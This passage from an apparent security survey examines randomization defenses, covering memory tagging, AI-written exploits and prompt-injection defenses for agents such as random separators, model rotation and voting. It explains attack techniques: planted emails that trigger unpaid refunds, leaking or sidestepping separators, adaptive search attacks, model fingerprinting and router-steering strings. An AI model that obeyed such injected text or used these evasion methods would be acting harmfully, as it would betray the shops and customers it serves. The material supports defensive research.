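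Attackers can also learn tags through timing. Processors run some instructions early, on a guess that the program will need them, and discard the results if the guess was wrong. An attacker can test a tag during this early work and tell from the timing whether it is correct, without causing a crash. Apple cites two studies, StickyTags and TikTag, that showed this on Google's Pixel phones and used it to get past tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel.

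Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement, introduced with the iPhone 17 in September 2025, combines memory tagging with measures to keep the tags secret. Tag values do not affect the processor's speculative execution, and the system frequently reseeds the random number generator that produces them. Apple also puts different types of data in separate areas of memory, so tags are needed only to protect the smaller allocations within each area.

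Apple's attack team worked on the system from 2020 to 2025. The team tried to rebuild earlier exploit chains, six of which Apple shows in its account, and could not restore any of them, even by substituting new flaws. This is better evidence than a test against unchanged old exploits, but it comes from the company that sells the phones. Apple also concedes that some overflows inside a single piece of memory remain possible. The earlier example of a user name that spills into the administrator byte is one such case, because both belong to the same record and would have the same tag.

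### Exploits written by AI

These defenses are valuable partly because they make attackers do more work, and language models have begun to do that work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the AI company Anthropic ran on its own model before releasing it to a limited group. The model took hours to write exploits that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. Anthropic engineers without security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

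Carlini and colleagues distinguish defenses that make an attack tedious from those that impose a hard barrier. They expect the first kind to become considerably weaker, because an AI model can work through the extra steps quickly and at scale. They count KASLR and non-executable memory as hard barriers and expect them to remain important.

Their own results complicate this classification of KASLR. The model built nearly a dozen exploits for the Linux kernel by combining two to four flaws, and in one of them the first flaw served only to get past KASLR. All of these attacks started from an account on the computer. KASLR is a hard barrier for an attacker who has only a flaw that writes to memory, since a model is no better than a person at guessing random bits. But a second flaw that reveals the address removes that barrier, and models are making such flaws easier to find.

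Remote attacks were harder. The model found many Linux kernel flaws that it could trigger over a network, but after several thousand scans it had not produced a working exploit for any of them. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to the kernel's combined defenses. On FreeBSD, the model wrote an exploit that took control of a server over the Internet. FreeBSD did not randomize the kernel's address, so the model did not need to leak it first, but the vulnerable code also lacked a standard check for stack overflows.

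Outsiders could check only part of this account, because over 99 percent of the flaws were still unpatched when it appeared. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper public models. That makes Mythos Preview look less exceptional, but it also means more attackers may already have some of these abilities.

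*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of defenses more systematically. The researchers gave AI agents 898 real flaws that developers had since repaired, each with an input that triggers it, and allowed two hours per flaw to build a working exploit. They started with the defenses off, then turned them on and repeated the tasks each agent had solved. The table shows the number of successes before and after.

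| Model | Ordinary programs | V8, Chrome's script engine | Linux kernel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 → 25 | 38 → 17 | 12 → 3 | 157 → 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 → 10 | 27 → 3 | 22 → 8 | 120 → 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 → 2 | 15 → 0 | 1 → 1 | 54 → 3 |
| Four other models combined | 30 → 0 | 7 → 0 | 1 → 0 | 38 → 0 |

The defenses eliminated 94 percent of GPT-5.4's exploits, but only 71 percent of Mythos Preview's. The surviving exploits got past ASLR with methods human attackers already used, such as partial overwrites, guessing a few remaining bits, and side channels.

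The experiment isolates the effect of ASLR better than field records do, but not completely, because each group of tasks combined randomization with another defense, such as a check for stack overflows or a sandbox around V8's data. Each agent also had only one attempt per setting. An agent that solves a task half the time would fail half of its repeat attempts even without defenses, so the table probably overstates the defenses' effect somewhat.

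GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, or about $31,000 for all 898. That comes to about $260 for each of the 120 exploits without defenses. If the same spending had produced only the 21 that survived, each would have cost about $1,480. Even several times that amount is little compared with the cost of weeks of an expert's time. This rough estimate leaves out the cost of finding the flaws, which the agents were given.

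Models may also reduce the unreliability that randomization causes. Cheng and colleagues' ExploitBench tests models on 41 flaws in V8. It runs each exploit under several random memory layouts, so an exploit that relies on a fixed address fails. Mythos Preview gained full control of the V8 process for 21 of the flaws. For one of them, its exploit worked almost every time, while the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time.

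Restrictions on access can keep these costs higher for some attackers. Wang and colleagues ran their main tests with the models' safety filters off. With OpenAI's usual filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit. Such restrictions may not last, since Cheng and colleagues expected in May 2026 that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available within 6 to 12 months. The UK government estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double every four months, down from every eight, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*.

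In May 2026, Calif, a small security company, announced the first public exploit for the Mac's kernel that works with Memory Integrity Enforcement on. Its researchers found the flaws on April 25 and had a working exploit by May 1. The AI model Mythos Preview helped find the flaws and develop the exploit, but Calif writes that getting past the protection also took human expertise. The exploit starts from an ordinary user account and changes only data, without redirecting the program. Calif withheld the details until Apple could repair the flaws, so it did not say in the announcement whether the exploit had to guess or learn any tags.

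## Randomizing an AI agent's prompts and behavior

AI agents can be attacked as well as carry out attacks. Suppose an online shop runs an agent that reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds. An attacker emails an ordinary complaint and includes an instruction to refund an order the attacker never paid for. The shop's software combines the system prompt and the email into one text and passes it to the model. Language models do not reliably separate instructions from data, so this attack, called prompt injection, may succeed.

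To protect this agent with a moving-target defense, a designer has to find a property that prompt injections depend on and honest emails don't. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025; since revised) examined 92 papers on defenses for AI agents and classed only five (5.4 percent) as moving-target defenses, the smallest of ten categories. One of the five uses honeypots and traps, so at most four rely on randomization alone. According to the survey, moving-target defenses can make agents unstable and much less reliable. They also make errors harder to reproduce, as software diversity does, unless the operator records the key for each request.

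### Randomizing inputs, answers and decoding settings

Some jailbreaks contain a string of odd characters that stops working if a few characters change. SmoothLLM, an early defense by Robey and colleagues, exploits this weakness. According to *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026), it makes several copies of a prompt, randomly alters each copy, and combines the model's results.

Suppose the system makes five copies, changes each one, and follows the majority. If a jailbreak has a 30 percent chance of surviving the changes in each copy, independently of the others, it succeeds 16 percent of the time. But if it consists of ordinary sentences and has a 90 percent chance of surviving in each copy, it succeeds 99 percent of the time. Voting therefore helps only against attacks that fail in most copies, and running five copies takes about five times as much computation as running one.

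Chen, Paliwal and Yan (2023), in *Jailbreaker in Jail*, randomized the choice of answer instead. They sent each question to eight chatbots, scored the answers for quality, subtracted points for toxicity, and picked at random among the answers above a threshold. On the most successful of four test prompts, three of the eight chatbots gave a harmful answer, while the combined system gave none on any prompt. Four prompts is a very small test, and the improvement probably came from the threshold, because once every harmful answer is removed, picking at random is no safer than always taking the best answer.

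*FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) varies the decoding settings, which control how a model chooses words from its probabilities. A company can do this even if it can reach the model only through another company's servers. One common setting is the temperature, T. The model gives each possible next word i a score z_i and picks that word with probability proportional to exp(z_i / T).

The opening words of a reply matter because, according to research that Shahriar and colleagues cite, safety training mainly affects the first few words. Suppose that, at temperature T = 1, the model begins its reply to a harmful request with a refusal 90 percent of the time and with agreement 10 percent of the time, a ratio of 9 to 1. At T = 0.5, the ratio becomes 9² = 81 to 1, so the model agrees only 1.2 percent of the time. At T = 2, it becomes √9 = 3 to 1, and the model agrees 25 percent of the time. If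 the system chooses between T = 0.5 and T = 2 at random, the model agrees 13 percent of the time on average, which is worse than always using T = 1. Random settings are therefore worthwhile only if they hinder the attacker more than the weaker settings help the attacker.

### Polymorphic Prompt Assembling

Developers often place untrusted text between markers and tell the model to ignore any instructions inside them. If a shop always puts customers' emails between braces, an attacker can send an email containing a closing brace, an instruction and then an opening brace. The instruction then seems to be outside the email, much as injected SQL seems to be part of a website's own command.

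Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, try to prevent this by making the markers unpredictable. Their method, Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, uses a list of separators, each with an opening and a closing marker. For every request, ordinary code picks a separator at random, puts the untrusted text between its markers, and names the markers in the system prompt so that the model can recognize them. The code can also pick the wording of the system prompt from a set of templates.

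They developed the separators in four steps:

1. They wrote 100 separators by hand, including brackets, rows of symbols, labels and emoji.
2. They took the 20 strongest attacks from their collection, had a GPT model write variants, and measured how often these got past each separator.
3. They kept 20 separators that failed less than 20 percent of the time.
4. They had a language model alter these separators, tested the results, kept the best, and repeated the process.

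This produced 84 separators that each failed at most 10 percent of the time, with an average failure rate of no more than 5 percent. Separators with at least ten characters and clear labels such as BEGIN worked best. Emoji separators never had a failure rate below 10 percent, perhaps because the model treated the emoji as decoration.

Wang and colleagues also calculated how much the random choice helps. Let n be the number of separators and q the average probability that an attack succeeds even though the attacker guessed the wrong one. If a correct guess always succeeds, the overall probability is

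P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) × q

With 100 separators and q = 5 percent, P is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95 percent. With 1,000 separators and q = 1 percent, it is about 1.1 percent.

In the first case, correct guesses contribute only 1 of the 5.95 percentage points. The other 4.95 come from attacks that succeed with the wrong separator, so even a list of a million separators would leave P at about 5 percent. The secret is which separator was chosen, and 84 separators provide about 6.4 bits of entropy, less than the 8 bits that Linux gives libraries in 32-bit programs. An attacker who knows the list might not need to guess, because one email can contain all 84 closing markers. The formula does not account for this tactic, which resembles using a no-operation sled to make one guess cover many memory layouts.

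Designers can easily add 94 bits of entropy by putting twenty random letters in each marker. They could also use ordinary code to delete the current marker wherever it appears in the email, so that even a correct guess would be useless. Neither change would reduce q much, because the model may still follow an instruction that comes with a similar marker or no marker.

### What the tests of Polymorphic Prompt Assembling show

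Wang and colleagues tested the method on an agent that summarizes text. They tried 1,200 attacks of 12 kinds, each five times, on four models. Another language model judged whether each attack succeeded, and human checks found its judgments 99.9 percent accurate.

| Model | Overall attack success rate | Most successful kind of attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.83% | Fake completion: 4.80% |
| GPT-4 | 1.92% | Fake completion: 5.80% |
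| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.28% | Role playing: 10.00% |
| Llama 3.3 | 8.17% | Role playing: 33.40% |

In a fake completion, the attacker's text makes the model appear to have already finished its task. In role playing, the attacker gets the model to adopt a character that does not follow the usual rules. Wang and colleagues write that the method stops over 98 percent of attacks across models, but they report rates that high only for the two GPT models.

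Picking a random separator and assembling the prompt takes 0.06 milliseconds, compared with 30 to 500 milliseconds for defenses that use a second model to check the input. Wang and colleagues saw no loss of quality on harmless prompts. They did not report attack success rates for the same agent without the defense or with a good fixed separator, so it is unclear how much of the protection comes from randomization and how much from well-designed separators and clear instructions.

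Another of their experiments suggests that the instructions matter a great deal. When they tried five system-prompt templates on GPT-3.5 with the same list of separators, the attack success rate ranged from 21 percent with the best template to 95 percent with the worst. They used the best template for their main test. An agent that chose among all five at random would have an average rate of about 47 percent, more than twice the rate for the best template alone. Okhravi and colleagues found a similar problem with rotating among platforms, where adding vulnerable ones can help the attacker.

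### How attackers learn the separator or do without it

The system prompt contains the current separator, so the separator leaks if the agent repeats its instructions. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) credit Perez and Ribeiro with showing that simple inputs can make language models reveal their prompts. The agent might also copy a marker into its reply while quoting the email.

Changing the separator for every request limits the damage from a leak, because the next request is unlikely to use the leaked separator. But an attacker who sees one separator per request will have seen all 84 after about 420 requests on average. Wang and colleagues also published their code, so a designer should assume that attackers know any list supplied with it.

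A leak is more dangerous if the agent reads several documents while handling one request. Suppose the shop's agent puts the same markers around an email and a web page that it opens later. If text in the email gets the agent to send the markers to the attacker's website, the attacker can add them to the web page before the agent reads it. Choosing new random markers for each document would prevent this and take almost no time.

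A deputy attack may not need a leak. The model has to be given the current markers, so an email could refer to "the closing marker" without quoting it and rely on the model to identify it. Randomized programs have a similar weakness when they contain the code that applies the key.

Circumvention attacks don't target the separators, so the separators' low entropy has no effect on them. For example, an email could describe a refund as a routine step that the agent must complete before it can answer the complaint. The model may identify this sentence as part of the email and still issue the refund.

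### Secrets that code checks and secrets that a model interprets

The filter in SQL randomization is ordinary code that compares exact characters, so an attacker cannot get a keyword past it without the secret number. A separator in a prompt looks similar, but the model interprets it together with the rest of the text. Nothing forces the model to ignore an instruction with the wrong separator or none.

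The shop could protect refunds with a secret that only software checks. For example, when an employee approves a refund, the shop's software could send a random 128-bit code directly to the refund system, which would refuse any refund without it. The model never receives the code, so it cannot leak it or use it on the attacker's behalf. An attacker could still deceive the employee, but could not get a refund by hijacking the agent alone.

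Some designers hide a marker in the system prompt and have code block any reply that contains it, because such a reply reveals the agent's instructions. This catches only exact copies of the marker. An attacker could get the model to write the marker backwards or to translate the instructions without including it.

### Adaptive attacks on prompts and secrets

An adaptive attack is one designed or tuned with knowledge of the defense. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks against 12 defenses for language models. Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defenses.

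In one attack method, a search program tries several malicious texts, scores the results, and keeps the best. A language model then rewrites these, and the process repeats. In another, the attacking model itself learns from the scores. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of tasks, the search program succeeded in 69 percent of cases, and the participants together succeeded in all of them.

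Nasr and colleagues did not test Polymorphic Prompt Assembling or SmoothLLM, but two of the 12 defenses they did test rely on information that attackers supposedly do not have.

Data Sentinel asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text. If the model fails to repeat the key, the system takes this as a sign that the text has hijacked the model. Nasr and colleagues got past this defense every time without trying to guess the key. They put text redefining the agent's task in front of the incoming data. For instance, an agent that should have judged the mood of a text classified it as spam or normal instead. Finding the key in the output, which code can do, therefore does not prove that the incoming text is harmless.

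MELON runs the agent twice, once with the real request and once with a hidden request to summarize the data that the agent's tools returned. If both runs make the same tool call, such as issuing a refund, an instruction in the data probably caused it, and MELON raises an alarm. An N-variant system does the reverse and raises an alarm when its copies behave differently. Against MELON on Llama 3.3, the search program succeeded 76 percent of the time without any information about the defense and 95 percent of the time with full knowledge of it. The rate was higher with full knowledge because the planted text included an instruction to behave harmlessly if the model was only summarizing.

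Two other defenses resemble Polymorphic Prompt Assembling but don't use randomness. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attacks from a standard collection succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time against both defenses. One successful attack presented the attacker's task as a necessary step toward completing the user's task, which works regardless of what the markers look like.

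These results make the low attack success rates reported for Polymorphic Prompt Assembling less convincing, because Wang and colleagues tested it on existing attacks and left adaptive ones for future work. The results do not show how that defense itself would perform. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power and detailed feedback. This shows that determined attackers can defeat the defenses in the study, but the study was not meant to measure how much effort a real attack takes.

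### Agents that have to follow some instructions

An agent cannot ignore every instruction in the data it reads. For example, a checkout page may instruct customers to log in, which an agent must do to complete a purchase. Li and colleagues built a test around such situations, with 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. The tasks average about seven steps, and each one includes helpful instructions from outside sources and requires the agent to adjust its plan as it works. They combined these tasks with planted instructions to create 560 attack cases. The table shows some of their results for GPT-4o.

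| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PIGuard, a separate detector | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT, which plans first and checks later changes | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL, which fixes the whole plan in advance | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

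Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching left the agent useful but stopped few attacks. The defenses that stopped almost all attacks also prevented much of the agent's legitimate work. Spotlighting's effect also varied by model, reducing the attack success rate from 11.9 to 3.8 percent on Claude Sonnet 3.5 but raising it from 11.9 to 14.9 percent on Llama 3.3.

Li and colleagues used one widely known attack template, so adaptive attacks would probably succeed more often. They focused on slightly older models because newer ones have probably been trained to resist this template. They did not test Polymorphic Prompt Assembling, but it faces the same problem. Its system prompt tells the model to ignore instructions between the markers, which suits an agent that only summarizes text. An agent that shops online needs to follow some of those instructions, but a marker shows only where the text came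 from, not whether an instruction in it is legitimate.

### Averaging over the randomness

Attackers do not have to learn a random key if they can find one input that works with most keys. Researchers developed this approach against image classifiers, programs that label pictures. To fool a classifier, an attacker calculates the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make a wrong label more likely. Some defenses randomly resized or shifted each picture before classifying it, so a gradient calculated for one version might not work for the next. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, overcame such defenses by following the average gradient over many random versions.

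The same idea works without gradients. For an attack text a and m randomly drawn keys k_1 to k_m, the attacker looks for the text with the highest average:

average success = (success(a, k_1) + … + success(a, k_m)) / m

Suppose one email works with 25 percent of the shop's separators and another with 75 percent. If the attacker tries each email once, the better one succeeds and the worse one fails only 56 percent of the time. After 20 tries each, the attacker can expect about 5 successes from the first email and 15 from the second, so it is usually clear which is better. The randomness makes the search about 20 times as long but does not prevent it. The attacker can also search on a private copy of the agent, since the code for Polymorphic Prompt Assembling is public and anyone can download Llama and DeepSeek.

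Choosing among whole models has the same weakness if there are only a few. *Moving Target Defense for Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples* (2019) describes a defense that chooses among three to six image models, and notes that an attacker might construct one picture that fools them all. *Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (2023) reports that greater variety among models made attacks on malware detectors less successful, but attackers who had partial knowledge and learned from repeated queries could still often evade the two most varied defenses.

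### Repeated attempts

A low attack success rate can give a false sense of security if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 1 percent and 300 attempts, this is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. The table includes two rates from the tests of Polymorphic Prompt Assembling.

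| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance | Attempts for a 95% chance | Time to reach 95% at ten attempts per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.17% (Llama 3.3) | 9 | 36 | 4 days |
| 1.83% (GPT-3.5) | 38 | 163 | 17 days |
| 1% | 69 | 299 | 30 days |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 | 300 days |

Real attempts are often not independent. An overall success rate of 1.83 percent could mean that each of the 1,200 attacks works occasionally, or that 22 of them always work and the others never do. Wang and colleagues tried every attack five times but reported only combined rates, which fit either case. If only 22 attacks work, resending one of the others never succeeds. But an attacker who goes through the collection in random order finds a working one after about 52 attempts on average, and can then use it every time.

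Changing the prompt for every request makes the outcomes of repeated attacks more independent. A successful attack becomes less reliable, but a failed one may work when repeated. With a fixed prompt and settings that always produce the same answer, a malicious email that fails once will fail again. Attempts are not independent if the attacker learns from each failure, because the chance of success then rises over time.

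A rate limit slows down an attacker who has to experiment on the shop's own agent. At ten attempts per day, an attacker whose attempts each have a 1 percent chance of working needs about a month to be nearly certain of success, which gives the shop time to notice. But the limit has to count all attempts by the same attacker, who can easily switch email addresses. It also doesn't stop an attacker from testing emails on a private copy first, or from sending one email each to 300 shops. If each shop's agent had a 1 percent chance of falling for the email, about three would.

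A lockout, which blocks the attacker after a failed attempt, can be much more effective, but only if the shop notices the failure. Suppose it detects a share d of failed attempts and permanently blocks the attacker the first time. Each attempt then succeeds with probability p, leads to a block with probability (1 − p) × d, or changes nothing. The probability that the attacker ever succeeds is therefore

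p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

With p = 1 percent, this is about 2 percent if the shop detects half of all failures, 9 percent if it detects a tenth, and 50 percent if it detects only one in a hundred.

A wrong guess at a memory address usually crashes the program, but a failed prompt injection may leave no obvious trace, because the agent simply answers the complaint. Honest customers have no reason to include a separator in an email, so ordinary code can raise an alarm whenever any separator from the list appears, much as the decoy addresses in R2C reveal an attacker who uses them. This catches attackers who guess separators but not those who ignore them. If the shop blocked senders automatically, someone could forge an email in a customer's name to get that customer blocked. The shop can avoid this by passing suspicious emails to an employee instead.

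## Rotating and combining models in a deployed agent

Randomizing an agent's prompt still sends every request to the same model, so an attack that exploits that model's behavior can keep working. A company can also vary the model by picking one of several at random for each query, which the survey *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) lists as a form of moving-target defense. Or it can send each request to several models at once and act only if they propose the same action, much as an N-variant system compares copies of a program.

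### Rotation and the weakest model

Suppose the online shop has three models to choose from for its email agent, and malicious emails get a refund out of them in 1, 5 and 20 percent of attempts. If the shop picks a model at random for each email, the average attack success rate is

(1 + 5 + 20) / 3 = 8.7 percent

After 20 independent attempts, the attacker has about an 84 percent chance (1 − 0.913^20) of having succeeded at least once. If the shop always uses the strongest model, the chance is 18 percent (1 − 0.99^20).

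Choosing some models more often than others does not solve the problem. If the shop uses model i with probability w_i, and an attempt against that model succeeds with probability p_i, the overall success rate is the weighted average Σ w_i p_i. An average cannot be lower than its smallest member, so no mixture beats always using the model most resistant to attack. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026) make the same point in *False Floors*.

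Rotation does just as badly if attempts are not independent. Suppose each email either always fools a given model or never does. Against the strongest model alone, 1 percent of emails work, and resending the others does not help. Under rotation, an email sent 20 times has a more than 99.9 percent chance (1 − (2/3)^20) of reaching the weakest model at least once, so at least 20 percent of emails eventually work.

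Bhatti and Vaddina's data show the same pattern. They used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests and formed random groups of three. On average, a model picked at random from a group gave a harmful answer to 34 percent of requests, and the best model in the group did so for 17 percent.

An operator that doesn't know which of its models is safest may still do better by choosing one on limited evidence than by rotating among them as a hedge. Bhatti and Vaddina also tested this, by choosing the best model on some categories of harmful request and scoring it on others. For groups of three, the chosen model gave harmful answers to 19.5 percent of requests. This was much safer than choosing at random, but choosing with hindsight would have lowered the rate to 12.8 percent. However, the least harmful of all 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

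### When rotation still helps

These calculations assume that each model's rate is fixed, but an attacker can often tune an attack to a particular model. Suppose a tuned email fools its target 60 percent of the time and the other two models 3 percent of the time. If the shop always uses one model, the attacker tunes the email to that model and succeeds 60 percent of the time. If the shop rotates among all three, the rate falls to (60 + 3 + 3)/3 = 22 percent. Most of this benefit disappears if the attacker can keep trying, because there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed. The attacker could also put three texts in one email, each tuned to a different model, if the texts don't interfere with one another.

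Bhatti and Vaddina measured how much an attacker gains from knowing which model an agent uses. In their data, attackers hid instructions in skill files, which tell an agent how to do a particular task. Agents that remarked on the hidden instructions did harm in 0.4 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for agents that did not. An attacker who knew the model could pick the wording it was least likely to remark on. For GPT-5.4, this cut the share of attacks remarked on from 22.6 to 3.0 percent. For the other four models, none of the available wordings lowered the share. Whether the attacks also did more harm depended on how Bhatti and Vaddina weighted the results. Hiding the model's identity therefore has some value, but in this test only for one model in five.

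Rotation also helps against attacks that need many steps on the same model. If the agent picks one of three models at random for each request, an attack that needs four requests in a row to reach the one vulnerable model succeeds with probability (1/3)^4, or about 1 percent. Rotating among platforms similarly stops attackers who need to keep control for a long time. This protection fails if one successful step has a lasting effect. For example, an email might get the vulnerable model to save a false note in the agent's memory, where the other models will read it later.

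Finally, rotation helps if the shop can detect failed attacks. Suppose an attack always works on one of the three models and always fails on the others. If the shop blocks the attacker after the first failure, the attacker has a 1 in 3 chance instead of certain success. If the shop notices only a tenth of failures, the attacker can usually keep trying, and the chance rises to 83 percent.

### Finding out which model is answering

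An attacker who wants to tune an attack to a model first has to identify the model. Asking for its name is unreliable, because some models wrongly answer that they are ChatGPT. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) instead sends a fixed set of questions and uses a small neural network to compare the answers with those of known models. Some questions ask about the model itself, such as the date its training data ends, and even made-up answers are useful if each model tends to make up a different one.

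The network identified the right model among 42 in 95 percent of cases with eight questions, and in 90 percent with three. The tests used system prompts and settings that were not in its training data. Accuracy was 81 percent for models that Pasquini and colleagues added to the database after training the network.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, identified models from one-word answers alone. He asked 94 models everyday questions such as "Name a smell" and counted how often each model gave each answer. Given answers from an unknown model, the method picks the model most likely to have produced them. Suppose model A answers "petrichor" 80 percent of the time and model B 10 percent of the time. If both were equally likely at first, one "petrichor" makes A eight times as likely as B. A second answer with the same split raises that to 64 times.

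| Questions, each asked once | Correct model among 94 |
|---|---|
| 5 | 28.1% |
| 10 | 54.5% |
| 20 | 78.2% |
| 40 | 92.5% |
| 96 | 98.4% |

An attacker who already knows that the shop uses one of three models should need far fewer questions.

Changing the agent's persona hides the model only slightly. Using 31 questions asked twice each, Parikh's method identified 98 percent of models with no system prompt and 86 percent of those told to be "Ava, a friendly assistant". Asking each question four times raised the rate for models with the persona to 91 percent.

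An attacker may not need special questions to identify a model. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) identified which of six models they were talking to with 98 percent accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation. They also trained a program to judge whether two conversations came from the same model with the same hidden system prompt. Given one matching and one non-matching pair, the program scored the matching pair higher 77 percent of the time, even for prompts absent from its training data. With 50 conversations per agent, this rose to 94 percent. An attacker could use such a program to sort a shop's replies by persona and learn which persona each attack works on.

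These methods are less useful if the shop picks a model at random for each message. The attacker can still learn which models the shop uses, but not which one will answer next. If the shop keeps the same model for a whole conversation, the attacker can use the first eight messages to identify it and the ninth to attack.

Identifying the model behind an agent is harder when its operator has modified a public model. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tested the LLMmap method on 22 models that developers had derived from others, and the method ranked the correct parent first for only five.

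Pasquini and colleagues also tested a defense against their own method of identifying models. The defense detected revealing answers and replaced them with answers from another model chosen at random, which cut the method's accuracy by more than half. But an attacker who switched to other kinds of questions did about as well as before. Even with 30 ordinary requests, such as asking the agent to rewrite a sentence, an attacker could identify the model 90 percent of the time, and a shop cannot refuse such requests without making its agent useless.

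### Steering the choice of model

Some companies choose the model with a router, a program that reads each request and sends easy ones to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. This saves money, but it also lets attackers influence which model they get by how they word their requests.

Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, searched for a short string of words and symbols that makes a router rate any request as difficult. Their program repeatedly replaced parts of the string and kept changes that raised the router's difficulty score. Adding the finished string to the start of a request usually sent it to the expensive model, even with routers not used in the search. Stating that the request was complex did not work well. Attackers can use such a string to get better answers than they paid for or to run up the operator's bills.

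Steering requests to the cheaper model is more dangerous if that model is easier to jailbreak. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this with two older models and 250 harmful prompts. GPT-4o, the expensive model, gave harmful answers to 10.4 percent of the prompts, and Mixtral-8x7B, the cheap one, to 76 percent. Four routers that sent half the prompts to each model had rates of 40 to 45 percent, close to the two models' average of 43 percent. Adding text that steered prompts toward Mixtral raised one router's rate from 42.8 to 73.4 percent. The same method had almost no effect on another router, but a different method raised that router's rate from 40.4 to 50.8 percent.

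Zhang and colleagues also cite a news report that adding "Respond quickly" to a harmful request reportedly caused GPT-5's built-in router to send it to a faster, less secure model, which answered it. The researchers built a detector for attacks that steer a router's choice of model. It caught at least 99 percent of known attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.5 percent of ordinary requests on average. Because they trained it on examples of such attacks, new ones designed to evade it might succeed more often.

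An attacker cannot steer a random draw this way, because the draw does not depend on the request. But it would still send half of the harmful prompts to Mixtral, so the rate would stay at about 43 percent. The rate would fall to 10.4 percent only if GPT-4o handled every request.

### Asking several models at once

Suppose the shop instead gives every email to all three models and issues a refund only if all of them propose it. An attacker then has to fool all three with one email. If their failures are independent, the probability is

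0.01 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.0001, or 0.01 percent

At the other extreme, every email that fools the strongest model also fools the other two. The probability is then 1 percent, and the weaker models add no protection. After 20 independent attempts, the attacker's chance of at least one success is 0.2 percent in the first case and 18 percent in the second.

The shop could also accept a majority decision, which would cause fewer interruptions.

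| Rule for issuing a refund | Independent failures | Nested failures |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest model proposes it | 1% | 1% |
| At least two of three models propose it | 1.2% | 5% |
| All three models propose it | 0.01% | 1% |

With these models, a majority vote is less secure than the strongest model alone, because the two weaker models can outvote it. Requiring all three to agree is never less secure than using the strongest model, but it is much more secure only if the models fail on different emails.

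N-variant systems can be built so that no single address works in two variants. Nothing in how language models are built prevents one text from fooling all of them, so they have to be tested for shared failures, like Knight and Leveson's independently written programs.

### How often models fail together

White and colleagues, citing 2023 research, write that jailbreaks carry over only partly from one model to another. Bhatti and Vaddina's data on harmful requests can be used to estimate how much the models' failures overlap. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how often all the models would fail if their failures were independent, based on the average failure rate for a single model.

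| Models in the group | Best single model fails | All models fail | All fail if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 21.6% | 15.7% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 16.6% | 9.1% | 4.1% |
| 5 | 10.6% | 2.9% | 0.4% |

The models' failures were partly correlated. Three models all failed on the same request more than twice as often as they would have if their failures were independent, but only a little more than half as often as the best of the three did. With five models, assuming independence underestimates the rate of joint failure by a factor of about eight. None of the 393 requests got a harmful answer from all 44 models.

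Bhatti and Vaddina also report results for AgentDojo, a set of tests in which agents meet prompt injections while doing ordinary tasks. They compared four or five configurations in each of 949 situations, where a configuration is a model with or without an added defense. The counts here are calculated from their percentages. With one type of attack, the best of four configurations failed in 12 situations, and all four failed in 7 of those. With another type, the best failed in 13, and all four failed in 9. In both cases, all four configurations failed in more than half of the situations where the best one failed, which is close to nested failure. With a third type and five configurations, the best failed in 20 situations and all five failed in only 5. These counts are small, and the overlap would probably be larger if the attackers had tried to fool all the models at once.

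Research on ordinary mistakes also suggests that models share many weaknesses. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions and found that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of questions, but voting provided no way to identify which one.

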